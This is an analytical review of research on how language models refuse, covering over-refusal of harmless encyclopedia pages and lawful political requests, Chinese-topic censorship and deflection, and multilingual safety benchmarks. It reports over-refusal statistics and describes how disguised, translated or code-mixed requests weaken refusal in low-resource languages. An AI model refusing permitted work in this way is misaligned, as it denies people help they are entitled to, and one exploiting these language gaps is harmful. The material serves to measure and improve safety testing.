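*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked refusals from July to September 2025 by asking models every two weeks to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics. Since the pages were ordinary encyclopedia articles, almost any refusal was an over-refusal. The last column of the table shows how many pages a model refused in some rounds but repeated in others.

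| Model | All pages refused | Pages on sensitive Chinese topics refused | Pages with inconsistent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 5.55% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.99% |
| DeepSeek-V3, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% | 0.22% |

The overall refusal rates are all low, but they differ widely between subjects. DeepSeek refused nearly a third of the pages on sensitive Chinese topics and refused about as often in Chinese, though political refusals elsewhere can vary with language. GPT-4.1's refusals were concentrated on American political figures. OpenAI's moderation tool, a safety classifier that Dai and colleagues tested separately, mostly flagged text for violence, even an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

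DeepSeek's refusals were also the most stable. It refused about 78 pages in a typical round, and its results changed between rounds for only seven pages. Many of its refusals were error messages rather than text from the model, which suggests a separate filter. GPT-5 refused about 37 pages in a typical round, but its results were inconsistent for 62.

Some refusal rates changed suddenly. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20%, though OpenAI had announced no change of policy on the subject. Each topic had only about ten pages, so 20% is about two pages, and a small change in the model could change the refusal rate a lot.

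Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 several pages 100 times each to check that the increase in refusals on abortion was more than chance. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular rounds. In the threshold formula, a refusal rate of 75% means b(s − T) is about 1.1, so the page was only a little above the threshold. A single test of such a page is weak evidence about whether anything has changed.

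The reasons models give for refusing are poor evidence of the cause. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, but the model repeated more than 380 articles longer than one it had refused as too long.

Models agree more about serious crime than about politics. In the search by Rager and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-70B, the compressed Perplexity model, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku all refused requests about cybercrime, human trafficking and weapons. They differed most on politics, and only DeepSeek-R1-70B refused requests about drug use.

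In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, models also differed in how they refused. The Claude models usually explained their refusals, while OpenAI's o3 was the most likely to refuse outright. Claude Opus 4 refused outright much more often on biology than on other subjects because of its safety classifier, which blocked even a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. The tests used requests chosen because models disagreed about them, so the results overstate how much models differ in ordinary use.

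Even though the models agree on refusing requests about serious crime, their thresholds for refusal may differ, because they will all refuse a request that lies far above every model's threshold. Many political requests are closer to the thresholds, where a small difference between models can change the response.

### Matching requests by severity

The same problem affects comparisons between subjects in a single model. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests about weapons, 60% of harmful requests about fraud, and 5% of harmless requests on each subject. In the earlier worked example, the second pair of rates came from a language in which harmful requests stood out less clearly. Here, the model may judge both subjects equally well, and the gap may exist only because the test's writer chose milder examples of fraud.

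Researchers comparing languages can translate the same requests, which largely avoids differences in severity, but comparing subjects requires different requests, such as one about fraud and one about weapons. The refusal rates for two subjects are therefore comparable only if the requests are equally severe. Otherwise, the difference between the rates reflects both the model's behaviour and the choice of test questions.

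Published tests rarely meet this condition. In long conversations without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 84% of the time on child safety and 60% of the time on suicide and self-harm. Anthropic warns against comparing such scores because it grades each subject by different criteria. The test-writing process can also remove the most severe requests. Zhang and colleagues used language models to write their scenarios, and safety measures blocked many of the most dangerous ones on biology and chemistry, so the remaining requests on those subjects are probably milder than a fair sample.

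Harmless requests also need matching, since some look more harmful than others. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) had 16 older open models play various social identities while classifying text. The models refused 14.7% of requests to rate how offensive a text was, 5.6% of requests to rate its politeness and 1.4% of requests to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Two Llama 2 models account for most of these refusals. Without them, the averages fall to 5.1%, 1.7% and 0.03%, but the order stays the same.

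One way to control for severity is to have people rate every request without seeing any model's responses, then compare refusal rates among requests with the same rating. Another is to use only harmless text, as Dai and colleagues did, which comes close to holding severity constant but can reveal only over-refusal. A third is to compare two models on the same requests. For example, the evidence that Mythos Preview was weaker than Opus 4.6 on illegal substances does not depend on whether the drug requests were as severe as the others.

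Even careful ratings depend on how severity is defined. It could mean how likely the user is to intend harm, how bad the harm would be, or how much the answer would contribute to it. In the classifier formula, a developer blocks biology requests above a 1% probability of harm and other requests above 20%. These probability thresholds are very different, but the developer applies the same rule to both subjects and blocks a request whenever answering it is expected to do more harm than refusing it.

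## Does the effect of language depend on the subject?

The effect of language depends on the subject for political requests. When asked in English, four models from Chinese companies refused to help with political activity in China 62 percentage points more often than with the same activity abroad. When asked in Chinese, the difference was 18 points. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the size or even the direction of one factor's effect (here, language) depends on another factor (subject).

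An average over subjects can hide differences in how language affects refusals. If switching to a second language lowers a model's refusal rate by 20 percentage points on fraud and raises it by 20 on politics, the average effect across the two subjects is zero. English isn't the safest language on every subject, since models gave weaker results on privacy in English in a joint test by several governments.

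### Measuring an interaction

The simplest measure is a difference between two differences. If R is a refusal rate and A and B are two subjects, then

interaction = [R(A, Chinese) − R(A, English)] − [R(B, Chinese) − R(B, English)]

A value of zero means that switching from English to Chinese changes refusal by the same number of points on both subjects.

The answer can depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or in odds. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a researcher at the Slovak think tank CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. An LLM judge scored how far each answer strayed from the country in the question to China and its official positions. On how a country treats its political opposition, 23% of answers strayed substantially in English and 65% in Mandarin. On the country's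 policy on Taiwan, 71% did in English and 95% in Mandarin. The increase in Mandarin was larger for political opposition in percentage points (42 against 24), but larger for Taiwan policy in odds (about eightfold against sixfold).

Mandarin raised the rate of straying more for political opposition (42 percentage points) than for Taiwan (24). But Taiwan's rate started at 71%, so it couldn't have risen by 42 points. Odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, have no upper limit. Mandarin multiplied the odds of straying by about six for political opposition and about eight for Taiwan, so the effects are similar when measured in odds.

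Odds are also the natural scale for the threshold model, in which the logarithm of the odds of refusal is b(s(x) − T). If a language raises the threshold T equally for every subject, the log-odds of refusal fall equally for every subject, even though the percentages don't. One threshold per language can therefore make the effect of language differ between subjects in percentage points, but not in log-odds.

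### Political activity in China and elsewhere

The most careful test of this kind, by Liu and colleagues, used 216 political requests on 18 topics, such as pension reform and voter identification. Each request was set in Chinese cities, in cities in a foreign democracy or in invented cities, and only the names of the places and the government changed between settings. The user wanted help either with organising other people, for example in a petition or a strike, or with researching and writing something alone. The user's aim was either to support the government's policy or to oppose it.

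The researchers gave ten models the requests in English. Four models came from Chinese companies (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four from American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). The other two were small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the share of requests that each group refused. All the requests were for lawful, peaceful activity, so refusing them looks like over-refusal.

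| Models | Set in China | Set abroad | Invented place | Organising others | Working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| American companies | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Small open models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

For the Chinese companies' models, organising others raised the refusal rate more than opposing the government did, by 27 percentage points compared with 15. The models refused 53.7% of requests to organise support for the government, but only 41.7% of requests to criticise it without organising others. Research on censorship in China has similarly found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but suppress posts that could bring people together.

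The models may also be more likely to refuse requests that involve organising people, whatever the subject. Liu and colleagues included 12 non-political requests, such as one about a charity book drive, and refusal of these rose by 8 points when the request involved organising others. That is much less than 27 points, but the comparison is imprecise because it uses so few requests and only four models.

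The four models also differed widely, which the averages do not show. DeepSeek refused 90.3% of requests set in China and 11.1% of those set abroad, but it refused requests to organise others no more often than requests to work alone. Doubao refused 61.1% of requests set abroad, and its refusal rate was 49 percentage points higher when the request was to organise others.

The models could usually tell the two kinds of request apart. When asked in Chinese to classify the requests instead of answering them, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95.2% of the solo political requests as not mobilising anyone. But in the English test, they had refused about a fifth of the requests they labelled this way. Doubao often refused even to classify requests about organising in China.

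Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese with the four Chinese companies' models. Organising others added about 29 points to the refusal rate, almost the same as in English. The gap in refusal rates between activities in China and activities abroad shrank from 62 points in English to 18 in Chinese. The effect of language therefore depended on where the activity took place, but hardly on whether it involved organising others.

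The study gives the gap in Chinese but not the two refusal rates behind it, so the smaller gap could mean that the models became more permissive about China or that they became stricter about everywhere else. If they still refused 24% of requests set abroad, they refused only about 42% of those set in China. If they still refused 86% of requests set in China, they refused about 68% of those set abroad.

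Either way, a single shift in the refusal threshold is unlikely to explain the result. In English, the odds of refusal were about 20 times as high for subjects in China as for subjects abroad. If switching to Chinese moved one threshold shared by all subjects, that ratio would stay at about 20. The two refusal rates in Chinese could then differ by 18 points only if they were close to 20% and 1%, or close to 99% and 80%.

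If the models treated invented places like foreign ones, as they nearly did in English, other results from the same test rule out both pairs of rates. Rates of 20% and 1% would give an average refusal rate of about 7%, but a 29-point effect of organising others requires an average of at least 15%. Rates of 99% and 80% would give an average of about 87%, but 23% of the answers in Chinese were deflections, so at most 77% could be refusals. The calculation is rough because it pools four unlike models, but neither pair is close to fitting.

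### Deflection in place of refusal

Deflections made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. A deflection sends users to official channels or hedges so heavily that it gives little direct help. If deflections count as failures to help, the gap in Chinese between China and abroad grows from 18 points to 32. That is still about half the gap in English, so deflection explains only part of the interaction.

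Counting only open refusals therefore understates how much political help the models withheld in Chinese, most of all for requests about China. If deflections were equally common for foreign and invented places, the figures imply that about a third of the answers about China were deflections, compared with just under a fifth of the answers about foreign and invented places.

The 23% figure is less certain than the refusal rates. Liu and colleagues counted a bare referral to official channels as a refusal, so the answers they called deflections generally gave some of the help requested. A stricter reader could call many of them partial compliance. The deflection label was also hard to apply. In the English tests, at least one of the two AI reviewers gave it to 408 responses, but both gave it to only five. The labels for the Chinese test were still preliminary.

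Other studies support the general finding. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts on subjects sensitive in China that DeepSeek-R1 censored but three other models did not treat as unsafe, and translated them into three languages. The table shows how often R1 censored the prompts and how many of the censored answers were open refusals. The rest were deflections, in which the model recited a stock passage praising China or its policies.

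| Language | Prompts censored | Open refusals among censored answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% (by selection) | 2.70% |
| Chinese | 99.57% | 0.02% |
| Korean | 81.34% | 0.00% |
| Farsi | 61.16% | 0.08% |

The model openly refused about 270 prompts in English but only about two in Chinese. Open refusals were just as rare in Korean and Farsi. Liu and colleagues ran their test of settings only in English and Chinese, so it can't show whether models also deflect more in other languages.

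The total amount of censorship varied by language, with a 38-point difference between Chinese and Farsi. English can't fairly be compared with the other languages because the researchers kept only prompts that R1 had censored in English.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tested R1 in Chinese on 646 topics from news articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. R1 gave an error message or a blank response on 12 topics (1.9%). On another 72 (11.1%), it mentioned the topic in its visible reasoning but left every keyword out of its answer, which was usually about something else. Counting only the errors and blanks would have missed six in seven of these failures.

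Failures were most common on legal institutions, politics and history, and there were none on technology or the environment. There were also none on 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, but that is a small sample. If R1 deflected on 11% of such topics, a sample of 20 would still contain no deflections about one time in ten. The audit had no English version, so it shows an effect of subject but not whether the effect of language depends on the subject.

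Newer models may refuse less often but deflect more. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models that can interpret images, mostly using photographs of politically sensitive subjects. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, outright refusals fell, while answers that favoured the Chinese government's account became more common. Counting only refusals would therefore make the models seem to have become more open.

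### Does the developer's country matter more than the language?

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each, to nine models released between 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused far more often than the five American ones.

| Model | Developed in | Refused in Chinese |
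|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek | China | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Five GPT and Llama models | United States | 0–2.8% |

The models that Pan and Xu tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese models refused much less often, and their refusal rates were closer to those of the American models. The main comparison of languages combines all the questions, so it can't show whether switching to Chinese had a larger effect on the more sensitive questions.

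Pan and Xu counted a response as a refusal if it contained certain stock phrases and had fewer than 100 characters, so longer deflections did not count. They checked accuracy to find other failures. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

Measured refusal rates also depend heavily on which questions researchers ask and what they count as a refusal. For DeepSeek models answering in Chinese, Pan and Xu found a rate of about 36%, Qiu and colleagues found 1.9%, and Naseh and colleagues found almost zero.

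If the language of a political question had the same effect on every model, the models would all refuse most in the same language. They don't. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3% of the responses were refusals, but they followed a different pattern in different models:

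| Models | Language of highest refusal |
|---|---|
| GigaChat, YandexGPT (Russia) | Russian |
| DeepSeek, Qwen (China), Mistral (France) | Arabic |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o (United States) | Chinese |
| Most others | Little difference |

The Russian models refused most often in Russian, but DeepSeek and Qwen did not refuse most often in Chinese. Both Russian models often gave a fixed message, which suggests a separate filter, while Mistral and Qwen mostly wrote their own refusals. The judge sometimes counted it as a refusal when a model said it did not know the person, so some of the high refusal rates in Arabic may reflect poor knowledge rather than a policy.

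Refusal also varied with the figure's birthplace. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often about people born in China, and the Russian models refused more often about people born in Russia. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. The main results give refusal rates by language and by birthplace, but not for combinations of the two, so they don't show, for example, whether YandexGPT's refusals in Russian were mainly about Russians.

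Language may affect the slant of answers more uniformly than it affects refusal. In tests by Yang and colleagues, asking in Chinese instead of English roughly tripled the odds of an answer that favoured the government's account. The odds rose in every model, including one from France and one from the United States, and by about the same factor regardless of the developer's country. The effect of language varied more among the four Chinese models in the CEIAS experiment. On the ten most sensitive topics, GLM-5 digressed to China in 8% of its answers in English and 62% in Mandarin, while Qwen 3.5 did so in about 14% in both languages.

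### Why the developer's country does not isolate regulation

Chinese rules could explain political refusals. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in China have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that threatens national unity or social stability. According to CEIAS, a model must also respond acceptably to at least 90% of 2,000 test questions before release, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. These rules give developers a reason to prefer deflection to refusal, but they don't show that developers trained models to deflect for that reason.

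The timing of the Chinese models' releases suggests that the rules may have increased refusals. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the rules took effect and refused 10% of their questions, while the three later Chinese models refused 32% to 60%. But ChatGLM also originated at a university, which may have made it less restrictive, and one early model is not enough to separate the two explanations.

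Chinese and American models are subject to different rules, but their developers may also use different training data, serve different customers and have different ideas about what a good answer is. Pan and Xu argue that such general differences would also affect less sensitive questions, where the gap was small. This is evidence against a general lack of ability, but weaker evidence against an effect of training data, because Chinese censorship has removed text about sensitive subjects in particular. A model could have learned less about those subjects, or learned mostly the official account, without its developer doing anything further to comply.

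Differences in how models answer prompts in different languages give some evidence that training data matters. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), models gave more opinionated answers to prompts in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, than in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. A model that learned from text in both scripts could pick up this difference regardless of its developer's country.

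Comparisons by country also depend on which models represent each country. Liu and colleagues matched 58 political requests, such as for help rigging elections, with 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. Models from Chinese companies refused more often than models from American companies on both sets, and the gap was 18 percentage points larger on the political set. But the study had only four models on each side, and about a quarter of the ways to divide the eight models into two groups would give a difference at least that large. The 18-point difference disappears without GPT-4o and Gemini. GPT-5.5 refused 90% of the political requests and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 88%, while DeepSeek refused 79%.

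Comparing the same model's responses to requests set in China and abroad avoids this problem, since the developer is the same. It shows that a model treats China differently, but not why. Chinese regulation is unlikely to have directly shaped the American companies' models, yet they refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad. They may have been responding to the danger that organisers face in China.

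### Race and ethnicity in English and Swahili

Outside Chinese politics, the clearest case of refusals that vary with both language and subject is GPT-5.2, which over-refused in English but not in Swahili. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* had the model complete 4,900 prompts in each language, made by combining 50 unfinished sentences, such as "A … tends to", with terms for social groups. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts, and 104 of those refusals (61.5%) concerned race or ethnicity. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none in either language.

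The paper's statistics imply that about 600 of the English prompts concerned race or ethnicity, so GPT-5.2 refused about 17% of these and 1.5% of the rest. The rate for some terms was probably much higher. The paper gives a refusal rate of 17.8% for "Black person", but this seems to be the term's share of all refusals, since it matches 30 of the 169. If each term appeared in all 50 sentences, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 prompts with that term, or 60%.

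Switching to Swahili lowered refusal by about 17 percentage points on race and ethnicity and by 1.5 points on other subjects. This is a large interaction in percentage points, but it doesn't show that Swahili affects race differently from other subjects. The refusal rate in Swahili was zero for every subject, so each drop equals the refusal rate in the other language. A single refusal threshold in Swahili, high enough to let all these harmless prompts through, would produce the same zeros.

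The prompts were harmless and the refusals were concentrated on a few terms, which supports the authors' suggestion that GPT-5.2 was matching English wording. But the model could also recognise the meaning in both English and Swahili and have learned to refuse only in English, because most of its examples of refusal were in English. Either process would produce refusals in English and none in Swahili.

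Translation might also have contributed. The researchers used Google Translate, and native speakers found systematic errors, including a literal rendering of "mixed-race" and an invented word for "Sikh". A mistranslated term may not be sensitive, so the researchers' claim that the difference in refusals does not depend on translation quality is too strong. However, errors could explain the whole result only if they affected every term that GPT-5.2 refused in English.

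A more serious uncertainty is how the researchers counted refusals. They used an LLM judge to detect stereotypes, label sentiment and compare meanings, but they don't say how they detected refusals. If they searched only for English phrases, they would have missed any refusals written in Swahili.

The missing refusals may also explain why the study found stereotypes in 39.2% of GPT-5.2's English responses on race and ethnicity but 51.2% of its Swahili responses. If the judge counted refusals as free of stereotypes, the English rate among prompts that the model completed was about 47%. Most of the 12-point difference would then come from GPT-5.2 completing sentences in Swahili that it refused to complete in English.

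Mixing English and Swahili in the same request would help test the paper's explanation. If English words trigger the refusals, GPT-5.2 should refuse some Swahili sentences that contain the English term "Black person" and stop refusing English sentences that contain the Swahili term. If it refuses according to the language of the whole request, it should still refuse the English sentences and answer the Swahili ones.

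## Do the prompts and languages in safety tests hide part of the gap?

Safety tests can hide a large refusal gap by leaving out the languages in which models do worst, or by averaging them with others. There is little evidence so far that tests also hide part of the gap by translating English requests instead of using ones that local people would write, though researchers often suspect this. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten large models with disguised harmful requests from ten countries. The models gave harmful help only 1.1 percentage points more often for harms specific to one country than for harms common to all ten.

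### Which languages do the tests cover?

Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The count overstates the problem a little, because a few dozen languages have most of the world's speakers. But Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo each have tens of millions of native speakers, and *LSR*, which describes itself as the first systematic test of how refusal weakens in West African languages, appeared only in March 2026.

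Researchers mostly test languages that have plenty of text online. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers published up to June 2025. The papers' test sets covered 111 languages, but 89.7% of the sets included a language from the best-resourced class and only 7.7% included one with almost no digital text. Chinese appeared 22 times, French 19 times, and Burmese and Tagalog once each.

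Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, found that only 7 of 27 safety benchmarks concentrated on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of 10 benchmarks of general language ability. Selection partly explains the contrast, since they included the ability benchmarks as examples of good method. Still, the ability benchmarks show that researchers can build tests in these languages.

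Leaving low-resource languages out of a safety test can hide most of a gap. A benchmark with only high-resource languages would not have shown the 44-point drop in refusal that Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource ones.

The label "low-resource" also varies between tests. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 languages and classes only two as low-resource: Malay and Bengali, which has about 230 million native speakers. It classes Czech as high-resource, though Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani put it in their lower group. A small gap for "low-resource" languages is therefore weak evidence about the gap for a language like Somali.

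### How an average hides a weak language

Suppose a model responds safely to 98% of harmful requests in six languages and to 80% in a seventh. If each language has the same number of requests, the pooled score is

(6 × 98% + 80%) / 7 = 95.4%

The model fails ten times as often in the seventh language as in any of the others, and that language accounts for five of every eight failures. The pooled score doesn't show this difference, because a model that scored 95.4% in all seven languages would have the same pooled score.

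Adding more languages can make the problem worse. With 19 languages at 98% and one at 80%, the pooled score rises to 97.1%. It also rises when the weak language has fewer requests, reaching 97.7% with 1,000 requests in each of the six strong languages and 100 in the weak one.

Real results can be just as uneven. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 gave at least some harmful help with 5.9% of the disguised requests on average. Its rate was 21.1% for requests from the United Arab Emirates, which were in Arabic, and averaged 4.2% for the other nine countries. Grok 4.20 averaged 30.6%, but its rate was 3.1% for American requests in English and 48.2% for requests from Spain in Spanish.

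The Frontier Model Forum advises developers not to rely on a single aggregate score and to report results separately by language and type of harm. Developers don't always do this. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, combined seven languages in its main results.

### Easy requests

A gap can also disappear because the requests are too easy to refuse. With the normal curves from the earlier worked example, suppose a model's refusal threshold is one standard deviation higher in a second language than in English. If the average harmful request lies three standard deviations above the English threshold, refusal falls only from 99.9% to 97.7%. If it lies one standard deviation above, refusal falls from 84% to 50%. The same shift in threshold produces a gap of about 2 percentage points in the first test and 34 in the second.

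This may help explain why Claude Opus 4.6's Arabic results differ so much between two tests. It did slightly better in Arabic than in the other six languages on Anthropic's own harmful requests, but did worst in Arabic by a wide margin on the disguised requests. But the requests also differed in content, and all the Arabic ones concerned the United Arab Emirates, so the comparison can't show that the language itself was the cause.

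Tests with disguised requests may be less common than tests with plain ones. In the review by Krasnodębska and colleagues, only 30% of the test sets were clearly described as including requests designed to get past a model's refusals.

### Do locally written requests widen the gap?

A translated English benchmark covers only the harms that its English-speaking writers thought of. In South Korea, for example, some fraudsters exploit *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit instead of monthly rent. A translated American benchmark is unlikely to include this kind of fraud.

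Choi and colleagues therefore used language models to draft requests separately for each country, and native speakers chose the best ones. Half the types of harm, such as online drug trafficking, were common to all ten countries, and half were specific to one country. Models gave harmful help with 44.2% of requests about the common harms and 45.3% of those about the local harms. Eight of the ten models did worse on the local harms, but the largest difference, for Grok 4.20, was only 4.3 percentage points.

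Two features of the test may have kept the difference small. The requests about common harms also mentioned local banks, apps and laws, so neither group consisted of literal translations. And the researchers kept only disguised requests that had already got past another model's refusals, which would tend to make the two groups equally difficult. The study therefore does not show whether literal translations make models look safer than they are.

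Ning and colleagues combined translated requests, locally adapted ones and text from local forums, but their main results don't separate the three. They used safety classifiers to pick out harmful forum text, so they would have missed any local harms the classifiers didn't recognise, which models may not recognise either. Their rules for adapting requests allowed the harm to become more severe but never less. More severe requests are usually easier to recognise, so this could raise refusal rates outside English and shrink the measured gap.

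*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected literal translations of harmful English requests, then rewrote each one to suit local life while keeping its harmful intent. The researchers gave both versions to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and calculated the probability that each model would produce a phrase from a list of standard refusals.

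| Language | Literal translation | Localised version |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.18% | 0.16% |
| Hausa | 3.57% | 3.95% |
| Swahili | 0.22% | 0.24% |
| Twi | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| Average | 1.05% | 1.15% |

On average, localising the requests made a standard refusal slightly more likely, so it did not widen the gap. But the probabilities were already so close to zero that they could hardly have fallen. The measure would also miss a refusal in words that weren't on the list, or in a different language, so the probabilities are not refusal rates. They therefore can't support Oppong and colleagues' conclusion that the models fail to start a refusal in over 98.8% of cases.

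The models' activations also differed little between the two versions. For three models and four African languages, the researchers measured how much of the English harmfulness direction reappeared when they compared harmful and harmless requests in each language. For Swahili in Llama, the figure was 27.3% with literal translations and 27.7% with localised requests. In the other 11 model-language pairs, it was below 9% for both. Localising lowered the figure in 10 of the 12 pairs, but never by more than 3.2 percentage points.

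Other studies have found large gaps with both locally written and translated requests. *LSR* used harmful requests written in four West African languages, phrased as a native speaker might naturally put them. Refusal fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55%. The 44-point drop that Aziz and colleagues found with machine translations of English requests was about as large. The models and languages were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it gives no reason to think that local wording widens the gap.

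A better test would compare requests about local and common harms of equal severity, each written in both English and the local language. If models refused the local requests less often in both languages, unfamiliar content would be the likely cause. If they did so only in the local language, the difference would depend on content and language together.

Choi and colleagues made part of this comparison, though for cultural awareness rather than refusal. They gave models everyday tasks in which the user would unknowingly break a local taboo, and checked whether the models pointed this out. Across seven countries, models did so about 47.5% of the time in both English and the local language, but only because differences between countries cancelled out. Models did better in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, by 0.9 to 6.3 points, and better in English for Turkey, South Korea, India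 and Japan, by 1.3 to 4.2 points.

### What translation errors do

Poor translations can make the measured gap larger or smaller, depending on whether researchers count refusals or harmful answers. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in English and 75% in a second language, and gives harmful help with all the others. The gap is 20 points by either measure. Then suppose a fifth of the translations make the request so mild that the model gives a harmless answer. In the second language, refusals fall to 60% and harmful answers fall from 25% to 20%. The gap becomes 35 points in refusals and 15 points in harmful answers.

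An unintelligible translation can have the same effect on refusals or the opposite one, depending on how the judge labels the response. The table shows how each fault changes the measured gap when the model is safer in English.

| Fault in the translation | Gap in refusals | Gap in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request sounds milder, and the model answers harmlessly | Larger | Smaller |
| Request makes no sense, and the response is off topic | Larger | Smaller |
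| Request makes no sense, and the judge counts the response as a refusal | Smaller | Smaller |
| Request sounds worse, and the model refuses it | Smaller | Smaller |

Translation errors are common. In samples of 500 items, Ning and colleagues found errors in 71% of Bengali translations and 36% of Malay ones produced by a language model without further checks. After automatic checks, revisions and human review, the error rates fell to 12% and 3%. They counted small faults such as punctuation as errors, so these figures don't show how often translation changed the harmfulness of a request.

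Many researchers check a translation by translating it back into English, as Wang and colleagues did for PolyRefuse. This check can miss word-for-word translations that a native speaker would find odd or meaningless, because they may still translate back perfectly. Bad translations are less likely to explain the Somali gap, since a native speaker verified Dahir's requests.

### Translating only part of a request

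Bilingual people often mix languages in one sentence, but most tests translate whole requests. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied 190 harmful requests, each with one part that asked for something and another that described the harmful act. They translated one part at a time into Spanish or Chinese and compared how often four models refused. The last two columns give the refusal rate with the asking part translated minus the rate with the harmful part translated, in percentage points.

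| Model | Refused in English | Difference, Spanish | Difference, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | +5.3 | +5.3 |
| DeepSeek | 97.4% | +5.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4% | +13.7 | +2.6 |

A positive number means that models refused less when the harmful part was in the other language. The effect was clearest for Mistral in Spanish, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.4 to 18.9 points. Using a second LLM judge, the researchers measured a difference of 12.1 points. Mistral's Spanish result was the only one of the eight differences to pass a statistical correction for running several tests, which guards against chance findings. However, the researchers added Mistral after seeing the results for Gemini and DeepSeek, so another study should try to repeat the finding.

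Mistral may recognise harm less well in Spanish, but the result could have other causes. The harmful part was usually longer than the asking part (in Chinese, 14.3 characters against 6.1), so translating it put more of the request into another language. Failure to understand the request doesn't seem to be the main cause for Gemini, at least, because the differences were still 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese when Zhou and colleagues counted only requests whose meaning Gemini could recover in both versions. They also tested 50 harmless requests, too few to show whether over-refusal changed, so they can't tell a higher refusal threshold from poorer recognition of harm.

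A test that translated both parts of each request would probably also have revealed Mistral's weakness. Mistral gave unsafe answers to 11.1% of the requests in English, 22.6% with only the harmful part in Spanish, and 21.6% with both parts in Spanish. However, translating both parts would not have shown that most of the increase came from translating the harmful part. Spanish and Chinese are high-resource languages, so these results may not hold when English is mixed with a low-resource language such as Somali.

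The study also lost some of its most dangerous requests before testing began. Seventeen requests about chemical and biological harms reached an automatic check of their meaning, but only three passed, because the checking model often gave no verdict on the others. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem when safety measures blocked many of their most dangerous scenarios. Researchers who use AI models to build or check their tests may end up with milder requests than they intended.

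### Faults that make the gap look larger

Some faults in safety tests exaggerate the refusal gap. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models with 400 harmful requests in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Models that refused up to 69% of requests in English refused as few as 0% in Yoruba, but much of this gap arose because they did not understand the requests, which also kept harmful answers in Yoruba down. Counting harmful answers instead of refusals may even reverse the gap for some languages. The highest rate of harmful content was 63% in English and 50% in Nigerian Pidgin.

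The same lack of comprehension can hide a gap if the judge counts failed responses as refusals. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model without extra safety training appeared to refuse all 500 harmful requests in Hausa, but the judge rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality. The model's responses often didn't address the request, and it was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless requests.

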